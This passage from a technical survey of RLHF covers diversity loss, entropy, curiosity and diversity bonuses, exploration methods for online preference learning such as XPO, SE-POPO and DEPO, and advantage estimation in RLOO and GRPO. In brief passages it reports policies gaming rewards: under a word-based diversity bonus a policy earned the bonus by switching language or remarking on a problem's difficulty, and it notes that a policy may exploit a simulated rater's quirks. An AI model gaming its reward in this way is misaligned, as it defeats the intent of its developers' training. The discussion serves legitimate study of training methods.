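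On UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, the share fell less, and for Gemma-7B it rose from 0.21 to 0.23, meaning that the wording became slightly more varied. But that model's responses also became more alike in meaning. Their average semantic similarity, computed by a separate language model, rose from 0.64 to 0.73.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, found a similar mismatch between variety of wording and variety of meaning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 10,000 user prompts and a learned reward model. On NoveltyBench, a test of variety, the average number of responses with distinct meanings fell from 5.28 to 2.08 per prompt, while the share of distinct four-word sequences fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the number of distinct meanings fell from 2.95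 to 2.31 while the variety of wording rose.

Token entropy is a doubtful guide to the variety of a policy's answers. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a policy can lose most of its distinct answers while still varying how it phrases them. Lanchantin and colleagues found that token entropy fell less in training with a reward model than on mathematics with a program-checked reward, and suggested that the reward model's non-binary scores might explain the difference.

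### Temperature and entropy bonuses

Most remedies for narrowing change how much a sampled response counts. They can't alter the 1.6% chance in the first round, but they can stop a useful response from becoming rarer later. Temperature instead changes the sampling itself, by dividing the logits by a constant before the policy draws each token.

Suppose an excellent response depends on one token that has a probability of 0.001, and a single alternative has the remaining probability. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the token's probability to about 1%, and its chance of appearing at least once in a group of 16 responses to about 15%. But the higher temperature also makes mistakes more likely at every other token. If the chance of a mistake at each of 300 tokens rises from 0.1% to 1%, the share of responses with at least one mistake rises from 26% to 95%.

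Sun and colleagues compared training temperatures of 0.8 and 1.0 for Gemma-2B. The higher temperature moderately increased the trained model's diversity. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.075 increased diversity more but lowered the reward. According to *STARE* (2026), which studies program-checked rewards, a higher temperature only delays entropy collapse.

An entropy bonus adds αH(π) to the objective. Without a KL penalty, the best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to e^{r/α}, regardless of its probability under the reference model. With α = 1, a response that scores 5 points above a million bad ones gets a probability of only 0.015%. A KL penalty limits this effect, but the bonus still favours spreading probability over responses whether they are good or bad. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that Shen similarly attributes the limited benefit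 of entropy bonuses in program-checked training to the vast number of possible responses and the scarcity of good ones.

Researchers have tried gentler versions, mostly with program-checked rewards. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a term based on each token's entropy to that token's advantage, but caps the term at a fraction of the advantage so that it can't make a negative advantage positive. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) has developers choose an entropy curve in advance, much as they choose a learning-rate schedule. These methods give more control over entropy, but entropy doesn't distinguish new ideas from new phrasings.

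### Rewarding curiosity

Curiosity bonuses reward a policy for entering unfamiliar situations. In Sun and colleagues' version, CD-RLHF, a small network predicts how the reference model's internal representation of the text will change when the policy adds its next token. The prediction error becomes a bonus for that token:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{ext}} + \eta\, r_t^{\text{cur}}$$

Here r^ext is the usual reward with its KL penalty, r^cur is the normalized prediction error, and η is the weight of the bonus. The small network keeps training, so its prediction error and the bonus shrink in contexts that the policy visits often. Tokens that were the policy's most probable choice get no bonus, which leaves about 20% of tokens eligible. On TL;DR, extending the bonus to every token did not improve diversity and lowered the average reward from 0.95 to 0.88.

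On TL;DR, CD-RLHF raised Gemma-2B's share of distinct word sequences from 0.21 to 0.28, about a third of the way back to the supervised model's 0.40. For Gemma-7B, the share rose only from 0.12 to 0.14, compared with 0.36 before RLHF. CD-RLHF's bonus did less to find higher-scoring responses. Average reward changed by between −0.03 and +0.16 across four models and two datasets. On TL;DR, however, Gemma-2B reached a comparable reward sooner, at step 2,500 instead of step 4,640.

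GPT-4 also gave all four models higher scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversations outside the training data, with Gemma-2B rising from 5.35 to 5.68. This is some evidence of better responses, but the bonus only measures how badly a small network predicts the next state, so a strange token can earn it as easily as a promising one.

### Multiplying the reward by diversity

Li and colleagues reward differences in meaning directly. Their method, DARLING, samples a group of responses to each prompt, and a classifier trained on human annotations decides which of them mean the same thing. A response's diversity is the fraction of the other responses that differ from it. If two of four jokes use the same pun, each of those two gets 2/3 and the others get 1. The method multiplies the reward model's score by this number, after scaling it to lie between 0 and 1:

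$$r_{\text{DARLING}}(x, y_i) = r_\phi(x, y_i) \times \text{Div}(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_n)$$

DARLING brought the 8-billion-parameter model's distinct answers back to 5.49, slightly above the starting model, and improved its win rates with GPT-4o as judge. Part of that improvement has another cause. Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which magnifies noise when the scores are close together, and DARLING omits this step. The researchers tested the two changes separately:

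| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.9 | 7.1 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7 | 61.1 | 2.08 |
| GRPO without the division | 52.6 | 68.1 | 2.28 |
| Diversity factor, with the division | 51.6 | 69.7 | 3.35 |
| DARLING (diversity factor, no division) | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 |

The diversity factor adds almost three points on AlpacaEval with or without the division. On creative writing, it adds more than eight points to standard GRPO but less than one point without the division. On Arena-Hard's hard prompts, DARLING scored 31.1 and standard GRPO scored 33.9, with overlapping error ranges. Rewarding diversity clearly preserves variety and seems to improve quality by a smaller amount.

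Multiplying reward by diversity also makes the result depend on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. If two responses each have a reward of −3, a unique one stays at −3, but a duplicate with a diversity of 2/3 gets −2, which is higher. Normalizing reward and diversity and then adding them avoids this problem. In Li and colleagues' test, this worked nearly as well as multiplication, with 53.2 on AlpacaEval and 5.23 distinct answers.

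The results also depend on how DARLING measures diversity. When the bonus counted new four-word sequences instead of new meanings, quality scores on chat prompts were similar, but the number of distinct answers was only 3.59. On mathematics with program-checked answers, the policy learned to earn this word-based bonus by switching language or commenting on how hard the problem was. DARLING itself, with a classifier trained for mathematics, raised a 4-billion-parameter model's chance of solving one of these problems in one attempt by 3.5 percentage points, and in 128 attempts by 7.6 points.

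Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, take the idea further for problems with checkable answers. A language model groups the solutions to each problem by strategy, so two uses of the quadratic formula count as one approach and factoring as another. The method then divides each solution's advantage by f^α, where f is the number of solutions that share its strategy and α is between 0 and 1. They averaged success on the AIME mathematics competition over 1 to 256 attempts. Ordinary GRPO lowered this average from the starting model's 0.302 to 0.273, while their method raised it to 0.335.

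Weighting advantages removes the dependence on the zero point, so the method might suit learned reward models, though the experiments don't test this. As a side effect, the division also shrinks negative advantages, so a common mistake gets a smaller penalty than a rare one.

### A distribution over rewards

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, object to diversity bonuses because they can rank a worse policy above a better one. Suppose a policy always gives the same response, with reward 1. In a group of two responses, its diversity is zero, so its reward multiplied by diversity is also zero. A policy that chooses with equal probability between this response and one with reward 0.2 averages 0.3 after the multiplication, despite its lower quality.

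Their alternative, ROSA, starts from the observation that developers are often unsure which reward function is right, since people want different things and reward models make mistakes. It replaces the single reward with a distribution ρ over reward functions R, and credits a group of n responses with the best score under each function:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\ldots,y_n \sim \pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \rho}\Big[\max_i R(x, y_i)\Big]$$

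Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, and one gives a point only to response A and the other only to response B. Under the average reward, every mixture of A and B earns 0.5, so a varied policy has no advantage. Under ROSA with groups of two, a policy that always answers A earns 0.5, while one that gives A and B equally often earns 0.75, because half its groups contain both. If the function that rewards A has a probability of 75%, the best policy gives A 75% of the time. The best policy never gives responses that neither function rewards, whereas an entropy bonus would leave them some probability.

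ROSA needs a plausible set of reward functions, and the evidence that it works comes from toy tasks and mathematics. In the experiment closest to a flawed reward model, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with eight simulated judges, of which six, three or one had the right answer. ROSA performed better under this noise than ordinary policy-gradient training and two cautious ways of combining the judges' scores, which were taking the lowest score and subtracting the standard deviation from the average. Simulated judges for problems with a correct answer are still much simpler than reward models fitted to human preferences, which may all share the same mistake.

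## Which responses should people be asked to compare?

With a frozen reward model, exploration can only help find high-scoring responses. If raters keep labeling new responses during training, exploration can also improve the reward model. Showing raters a response of uncertain quality can be useful even if the response is bad, because their choice makes later scores more accurate. Labels cost far more than samples, so it matters which pairs of responses improve the reward model most.

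Online DPO with fresh labels leaves the choice of responses to chance. In each round, the policy writes two responses, a rater picks one, and the policy trains on all the comparisons so far. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can fail even when only two responses are possible. If the reference model rarely gives the better one, there is a fixed chance that every policy in the first ½e^{1/(8β)} rounds falls short of the best by at least 1/8. At β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds.

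### Optimism

Most deliberate methods are based on optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means acting as if the most favourable hypothesis that still fits the data were true. Suppose the comparisons so far show that response A scores about 1, B between −0.5 and 1.5, and C between −1.5 and 0.5. An optimistic learner tries B. If B really scores 1.5, the learner has found a better response. If it doesn't, the new comparisons lower the top of B's range, and the learner returns to A. C is as uncertain as B, so a curiosity bonus would reward both equally, but an optimistic learner has no reason to collect labels for C because even its best case is worse than A.

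In preference learning, the hypotheses are reward functions. An optimistic learner picks the one that maximizes

$$\log P(\text{comparisons} \mid r) + \alpha \max_{\pi} J(r, \pi)$$

where J(r, π) is the KL-penalized objective computed with reward function r. The first part measures how well r explains the raters' choices. The second is the best value that any policy could reach if r were true, and α sets its weight. This formula has two difficulties. Adding a constant to every score raises the second part without changing the first, so something must fix the zero point. The maximum over policies is also expensive, since every candidate reward function has its own best policy.

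### A bonus inside the DPO loss

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), the method that Xie and colleagues propose, solves both problems with one extra term. For a given reward function, the best attainable value for a prompt is β log Z(x), as the derivation of π* showed. Call it V(x). Rearranging the closed form of the optimal policy π gives, for every response y,

$$V(x) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

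Since this holds for every response, it also holds on average over responses from the reference model. Now fix the zero point so that these responses have an average score of zero. The reward drops out, and the only part that still depends on the policy is

$$V(x) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] + \text{const}$$

A reward function is therefore optimistic when its optimal policy gives low probability to the reference model's usual responses. XPO adds this to the DPO loss, summed over all the rounds so far:

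$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{XPO}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \alpha \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$$

where ỹ_i is the response that the reference model gave in round i. Minimizing the new term pushes probability away from these responses and towards others, while the DPO part keeps the policy consistent with the raters' choices.

In the earlier example with three responses, policies P and Q had the same DPO loss but gave the unjudged response C probabilities of 10% and 90%. The average log-probability of the reference model's responses is −1.08 under P and −2.84 under Q, so XPO's extra term favours Q. This would be reckless offline, where raters would never judge C. Online, Q usually generates C, so raters soon judge it. Q's probabilities imply that C scores four points above A. If a rater prefers A, that comparison adds about 4 to the DPO loss, compared with 0.02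 if C wins, and the next policy gives C a lower probability.

XPO also changes where the two responses come from, sampling one from the current policy and the other from the reference model. According to Xie and colleagues, sampling both from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration when β is small, even if the reference model has good coverage.

Their guarantee assumes that some candidate policy is optimal and that no candidate strays too far from the reference model on any response. Leaving out logarithms and polynomial factors in the reward range, the number of comparisons that XPO needs is about

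$$T \approx e^{4R_{\max}} \cdot \frac{C_\Pi \log |\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here R_max is the range of the true rewards, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and ε is the permitted shortfall. The factor C_Π, called coverability, asks how well the best possible sampling distribution μ would cover every candidate policy:

$$C_\Pi = \min_{\mu}\, \max_{\pi,\, y}\, \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

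With two possible responses, an even split keeps this ratio at 2 or less, however rarely the reference model gives one of them. XPO therefore succeeds on the problem on which online DPO fails. The guarantee bounds the number of labels needed and assumes that the optimizer finds the minimum of the loss. The bonus makes the loss non-convex, and Foster and colleagues' hardness result, described earlier, rules out a general guarantee of short running time.

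Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model in three rounds, using a preference model instead of raters. Compared with the same procedure without the bonus, XPO raised the final win rate from 27.3% to 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 24.9% to 27.2% on Arena-Hard, though it was slightly behind on both after the first round. They warn that a different random seed can change these scores by 3 to 4 points, more than the gains. A published model that used a cruder form of exploration, training on the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt, reached 31.7% on AlpacaEval and 23.1% on Arena-Hard, but needed four times as many responses.

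### Why a sure winner teaches so little

The factor e^{4R_max} makes XPO's guarantee uninformative for many real questions. If raters prefer a correct answer to a wrong one 999 times out of 1,000, their rewards differ by 6.9 under the Bradley–Terry model, and the factor is about a trillion.

The shape of the logistic function causes this. Suppose the best response A scores 10, a fairly good response B scores 8, and the reference model nearly always gives a response that scores 0. Compared with that response, A loses one comparison in 22,000 and B loses one in 3,000. Raters would have to make thousands of comparisons to see either lose once, and many more to tell A and B apart. If raters compare A with B directly, A wins 88% of the time, and a few dozen comparisons are enough to show that A is better.

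Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, put this as a relation between two kinds of error. When the true gap between two responses is Δ, a small error in the predicted win probability corresponds to an error in the reward of roughly

$$\text{reward error} \approx \frac{\text{probability error}}{\sigma'(\Delta)}, \qquad \sigma'(\Delta) = \sigma(\Delta)\,(1 - \sigma(\Delta))$$

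The slope of the sigmoid, σ′, is 0.25 when the reward gap between two responses is zero, 0.0066 when it is five points and 0.000045 when it is ten. Comparisons only measure win probabilities, so the error in the reward gap inferred from them grows exponentially with the gap. XPO has this problem once its policy is much better than the reference model, because the policy then wins nearly every comparison against it and the labels give almost no information about how to improve the policy further.

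Chen and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called SE-POPO (Self-Exploring Preference-Incentive Online Preference Optimization). It divides training into intervals, each with a fixed opponent. The first opponent is the reference model, and each later one is the policy produced by the previous interval. In every round, the current policy and the opponent each generate a response, and a rater compares the two.

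They also change the bonus. In place of the highest attainable reward, SE-POPO adds the probability of beating the opponent:

$$G(r) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_r,\; y' \sim \pi_{\text{opp}}}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)\big]$$

where π_r is the optimal policy for r. A win probability can't exceed one, so a reward function gains almost nothing by promising a lead of ten points instead of five.

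The proof links win probabilities back to rewards. Let y* be the best response, y the policy's response and y′ the opponent's. If y leads y′ by at most one point, then

$$r(y^*) - r(y) \le 20\,R_{\max}\big[P(y^* \succ y') - P(y \succ y')\big]$$

The error now grows in proportion to the reward range instead of exponentially. This requires an opponent close to the policy's level, which the intervals provide. As long as the opponent is far below the best response, the best response beats it almost every time, so a policy that learns to win nearly as often must score higher than the opponent by at least a constant amount. After about R_max intervals, the opponent is close to the best response.

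With d features describing each pair, and with |𝓡| candidate reward functions, SE-POPO needs on the order of

$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^{7}\,\log|\mathcal{R}|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For a range of 6.9 points, the seventh power is about 750,000. That is far below a trillion, but it's still no basis for a labelling budget. The main proof also assumes that win probabilities are a linear function of the features, although Chen and colleagues extend it to more general cases.

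Computing the bonus exactly would require new samples during every update. Chen and colleagues found this too slow and kept only the part that depends on the opponent's response, so in practice their bonus, like XPO's, lowers the probability of responses that the opponent gave. As a side effect, both methods produced responses about 4% longer than DPO's, because long responses have low probabilities.

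Chen and colleagues tested the choice of opponent separately, using ordinary DPO without any bonus. After two rounds, the win rate over the starting model was 87.0% when both responses came from the latest policy and 86.8% when one came from the reference model, but the average rewards already differed clearly, at −3.35 and −4.09. After the third round, the win rates were 91.2% and 89.4%. With the reference model as the opponent, the rewards changed little between the second and third rounds, which fits their explanation of why the policy stops learning from a weak opponent.

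### Testing the gap that matters

A poor choice of opponent can waste labels in more than one way. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves lower bounds for two common choices of opponent, each using a problem with three responses and no prompt.

They first criticize value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), an optimistic method that samples both responses from the current policy. Suppose response A scores 1, B and C score 0, and the method measures its optimism relative to A. If nobody has compared A with anything yet, B and C might be much better as far as the learner knows, so the optimistic policy writes B and C. Raters then repeatedly compare B with C. Because these comparisons provide no information about A, the uncertainty remains and the policy keeps avoiding A. With a probability of at least 16%, the policy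 stays at least half a point below the best for the first ½e^{r_max/β} rounds, where r_max is the largest reward the learner considers possible. That is more than 200 million rounds for r_max = 1 and β = 0.05.

XPO avoids this problem because the reference model provides both the responses it compares against and the baseline for its optimism. Li and Yan's other example does apply to XPO. As with the responses scoring 10, 8 and 0 above, the reference model nearly always gives the worst response, both good ones beat it, and the comparisons never distinguish between the two. If the reference model gives each good response with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the policy can remain worse than the best one for 10,000 rounds. The bound is weak in absolute terms, since it guarantees a shortfall of only 0.01 with a probability of 1/64, but it shows that XPO's exponential dependence on the reward range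 is not just an artefact of a loose proof.

Li and Yan address this by updating, in every round, both the baseline for judging responses and the policy that supplies the comparison response. The learner is optimistic about how much better a response might be than the current policy's, and the next policy favours responses for which this gap is uncertain. Raters then compare one response from the current policy with one from the next, so each label provides information about the gap that prompted the exploration. The comparisons also stay close because the policy that supplies the comparison response improves along with the learner.

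They measure success by regret, the total shortfall summed over T rounds, and bound it by a polynomial in the other quantities times

$$T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$$

This bound is √T when β = 0 and T^{2/3} when β = 1, so a stronger KL penalty slows learning. Li and Yan describe their algorithm as the first whose regret grows polynomially in every parameter. SE-POPO already had a polynomial bound on the number of comparisons, but for a penalty that shrinks as training gets longer. The new bound grows at least as fast as the square of the number of possible responses, so it can't be used directly for text. The paper's argument is also purely theoretical, so its sampling rule is more valuable than its rate.

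### Counting what past comparisons have covered

The bonuses so far don't keep a record of which kinds of comparison raters have already made. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add one. Their method, DEPO, turns each response into a vector by averaging the reference model's internal representations over its tokens and projecting the result to 512 dimensions. A pair of responses has the feature vector ψ, the difference between the two. A matrix accumulates the vectors of all past pairs, and a new pair receives an uncertainty radius b:

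$$V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s \le t} \psi_s \psi_s^\top, \qquad b_t(\psi) = c\,\sqrt{\psi^\top V_t^{-1} \psi}$$

Suppose λ = c = 1 and there are two dimensions, tone and factual detail. After 99 comparisons between responses that differed by one unit in tone only, V has the entries 100 and 1 on its diagonal. Another such pair has a radius of 0.1, while a pair that differs by one unit in factual detail only has a radius of 1. DEPO adds the radius b to the estimated lead inside the win probability, so the bonus becomes σ(estimated lead + b). SpannerSampling uses a similar test to decide which pairs to send for a reward query.

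The new term in Zhang and colleagues' regret bound is never smaller than the one it replaces, and the bound still contains an exponential in the reward scale. The new term is proportional to √(dT/γ), and it replaces d√T when the comparisons cover all d directions of the feature space to at least a degree γ. Zhang and colleagues also assume that each feature vector has a length of at most 1, so the coverage summed over all directions can't exceed 1, and γ can't exceed 1/d. This means √(dT/γ) is always at least d√T.

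Their practical objective raises another doubt because it evaluates the bonus only on stored pairs. The radius for those pairs doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so it can only change how strongly each pair pushes the policy. As printed, the push also raises the probability of the opponent's response, whereas SE-POPO's lowers it. This may be a misprint.

DEPO nevertheless had the best results in their comparison, which used an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, three rounds of training and a reward model as the rater. The held-out prompts have the same reward model as judge, and AlpacaEval has a different one:

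| Method | Win rate, held-out prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.5 ± 0.7 | 36.1 ± 0.6 |
| XPO | 72.9 ± 0.6 | 38.2 ± 0.7 |
| POPO (SE-POPO's core) | 73.2 ± 0.5 | 40.1 ± 0.7 |
| DEPO | 74.1 ± 0.5 | 41.6 ± 0.6 |

On held-out prompts, all the methods score within 1.6 points of one another. Doubling the weight of DEPO's bonus lowered its win rate to 72.4%, level with DPO's. The gains on AlpacaEval are larger, but Chen and colleagues, who used the same two tests, argue that such benchmarks are a poor measure of exploration because their judge's preferences differ from the rater's. The AlpacaEval scores for DPO, XPO and POPO are also within 0.05 points of those Chen and colleagues had already published. Because the error ranges exceed half a point, such close agreement makes it hard to treat the table as an independent replication.

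Zhang and colleagues also tried DEPO on programming problems, where they ran test cases to decide which of two programs was better. With DEPO, the model solved 18.8% of medium-difficulty problems at the first attempt, compared with 14.5% with DPO and 15.2% with XPO. On hard problems, DEPO beat XPO by only 0.3 percentage points.

### How many labels does exploration save?

These experiments compare final scores after a few large batches of labels. They don't measure how many labels a method needs to reach a given quality, which is what the theory is about. Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026). They trained Gemma models with 9 billion parameters and plotted the win rate against the number of comparisons.

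The experiments used 200,000 training prompts on subjects from writing and summarization to code and science. Each prompt yielded one comparison, in batches of 64. A larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, simulated the human rater. It scored both responses, converted the scores into a Bradley–Terry probability, and used that probability to sample a choice. To evaluate a policy, the researchers had it respond to 1,000 new prompts, choosing the most likely token at each step. The simulated rater then compared each response with the starting model's.

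The experiment had four arms, with reward models and policies of about the same size:

| Arm | Source of the responses | Training | Pair shown to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Reward model first, then policy, after all labels have arrived | Two random samples |
| Periodic | New policy every 400 batches | Both models start afresh each time, with all labels so far | Two random samples |
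| Online | Current policy | Small updates to both models after every batch | Two random samples out of 16 |
| Information-directed | Current policy | As in the online arm, plus an ensemble | The most informative pair out of 16 |

The periodic arm gets its first new policy only after 400 batches, or 25,600 labels. Shorter periods work better, but training both models from scratch each time soon takes too much computation. Incremental updates avoid retraining from scratch.

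The information-directed arm needs an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty to find informative pairs. Asghari and colleagues attached 100 small networks to the reward model's shared backbone, each of which scores responses separately. Each combines a random network that never changes with one that learns from the labels. The trained parts compensate for the random ones where labels are plentiful, so the scores differ mainly where labels are scarce. The additions increase the number of parameters by less than 5%. Other researchers instead use such disagreement to keep the policy away from uncertain responses.

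For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. Each member z of the ensemble predicts the probability p_z that a rater would prefer one response to the other, and the rater sees the pair for which these predictions vary most:

$$(y, y') = \arg\max_{y,\,y'}\; \text{Var}_z\big[p_z(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

This differs from choosing the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict. If all the members predict 50%, the outcome is as hard to predict as possible, but the variance is zero and the members would learn nothing from the label. If half of them predict 90% and the other half 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16 and the label will show which half is wrong. If half predict 99% and the others 95%, the variance is only 0.0004, so the rule also avoids near-certain choices, which cause the exponential factor in XPO's bound.

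One prompt in the paper was to classify a remark about water-rich foods as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

Unlike XPO, this arm doesn't push the policy towards unfamiliar responses. It explores passively when it samples the 16 responses and deliberately when it chooses two of them for raters to compare. Raters therefore never see an excellent response that is too rare to appear among the 16. The method needs fewer labels but not fewer samples. It generates 32 responses for every label, counting those for the further 64 unlabelled prompts per batch used to train the policy.

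**The late collapse.** Online runs had a problem of their own. Their win rate rose for a while and then fell steeply. Keeping an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate limited the damage, but both gave a lower win rate than a run that avoided the collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented it with a small positive constant δ, which they call an "affirmative nudge". For a pair of responses y and y′, the update is

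$$\Delta\theta = \big(p(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \delta\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \beta\,\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}\big[\bar\pi \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big]$$

where the KL divergence is summed over the tokens of the response. The policy π̄ is a moving average of the policy's recent weights and takes the place of the frozen reference model, so the anchor moves along with the policy. Each pair enters twice, once in each order. If the reward model gives y a 70% chance of winning, then without the constant y gets a weight of +0.2 and y′ gets −0.2. With δ = 0.05, a value chosen here for illustration, the weights become +0.25 and −0.15.

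Asghari and colleagues show that the constant works but don't explain why. If both responses were ordinary random samples from the policy, the constant would have no effect on average, because a policy can't raise the probability of all its responses at once. In these runs, however, the policy samples only from its five most likely tokens at each step, and three quarters of the training pairs consist of responses with particularly high and low scores, so the constant can have a systematic effect. It may keep probability on the kind of text that the policy already writes. Without it, pairwise training can make both responses in a pair less likely, as Tang and colleagues observed.

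The information-directed arm needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that the offline arm reached with 200,000, a reduction of more than a factor of ten. Asghari and colleagues say earlier work on active exploration had reported factors of two to five on a narrower range of prompts. In a separate test, updating the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model, did somewhat better than the offline arm but much worse than the online arm. This agrees with Swamy and colleagues' argument that judging is easier to learn than writing. The factor of ten therefore reflects the whole method, including online updates and the constant, and not only the choice of informative pairs.

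The abstract also gives a much larger figure: a million labels should achieve what offline training achieves with a billion. This is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to the win rates of both arms, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. For the saving to grow from a factor of 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, the exponent b must be about twice as large for the information-directed arm as for the offline one. The formula also assumes that the win rate approaches 100% as labels accumulate. A billion labels is 5,000 times as many as there were training prompts, and a small error in either exponent would change the result greatly.

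Even the measured factor of ten applies only to a simulated rater. The same Gemini-based reward model supplies the labels and scores the result, so a policy that learns to exploit its quirks gets a higher win rate, and the evaluation would not reveal this. Scoring every arm with the same model makes the comparison fairer, but the most efficient learner may also be the quickest to find the quirks. Asghari and colleagues chose a simulator much larger than the policy so that its choices would be complex, like people's. But it still uses a single fixed scoring function and follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and a Gemma-based reward model may fit a Gemini-based rater's choices more easily than those of people who disagree with one another.

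Other teams can't simply rerun the experiment with human raters, because the prompts come from an internal collection and Asghari and colleagues state that they did not intend to give enough detail to reproduce the results. They developed all four arms by trial and error, so the size of the saving also depends on how well they tuned the offline arm.

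## How does one score for a whole response become an update to its tokens?

Policy-gradient algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and in whether every token in a response gets the same one. The simplest algorithms compare whole responses with one another.

### Comparing whole responses

Subtracting a baseline makes the update less noisy without changing its average. For any number b that doesn't depend on the sampled response,

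$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always add up to one, so a push that is equal for all responses cancels on average.

Suppose a policy samples responses A and B equally often, and A earns a reward of 10 while B earns 11. A single weight θ controls the choice, with π(A) = σ(θ), so the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Without a baseline, sampling A contributes +5 to the update and sampling B contributes −5.5. The average of −0.25 favours B, but each update is at least 20 times as large as that average, and half of them point the wrong way. If we subtract a baseline of 10.5 from each reward, both responses contribute exactly −0.25.

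The simplest baseline that Ahmadian and colleagues tested is a moving average of all past rewards, which ignores that some prompts earn higher scores than others. If the policy writes K responses to each prompt, the other responses can provide a baseline for that prompt. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) does this:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j = \frac{K}{K-1}\big(R_i - \bar R\big)$$

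where R̄ is the average over all K responses. Leaving out the response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that response, as the proof requires. Subtracting R̄ instead shrinks the expected update by a factor of (K−1)/K, which has the same effect as a slightly lower learning rate.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematics, subtracts R̄ and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For the four responses from the first section, the three calculations give:

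| Reward | Reward minus average | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.67 | −0.82 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.67 | −0.82 |

The population standard deviation here is 0.61. Some code, including Lambert's, uses the sample standard deviation of 0.71, which gives 1.41 and −0.71 instead of 1.63 and −0.82.

### The same number for every token

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the update splits into one term per token:

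$$A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Every term contains the same A, so a comma gets the same advantage as the words that earned the score.

This is still correct on average. Among responses that begin with the same text, those whose next token tends to lead to better endings score higher on average, so that token gets a larger push. If the choice of token makes no difference, the token appears in good and bad responses alike, and its pushes cancel for the same reason that the baseline does.

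The cancellation takes many samples. Suppose the policy chooses equally often between two wordings, one of which raises the score by 0.1, while the rest of the response makes the score vary with a standard deviation of 1. After n responses that involve this choice, the difference between the two average scores has a standard error of 2/√n, so the effect reaches two standard errors only after 1,600 responses. Baldo and colleagues used rounds of 512 responses, less than a third of that number, even if the choice arises in every response.

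*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, describes giving every token the same advantage as a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter responses. RLHF responses are typically about 500 tokens long. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, averages about 23,000 tokens on competition mathematics, so a single advantage value applies to far more token choices.

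### Dividing by spread and by length

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the advantages do not depend on the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005 produce the same advantages as rewards of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. In a group of two responses, the better one always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however close their scores are. Prompts with near ties therefore influence the policy as much as prompts with clear differences, which is risky if the small differences are only noise in the reward model.

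When a program checks the answers, the division also changes how much weight each prompt gets. It raises the advantage of a right answer from 0.94 to 3.87 if only one of 16 answers is right, but from 0.5 to 1 if eight are. Training then gives extra weight to prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves, so it no longer follows the gradient of the average reward.

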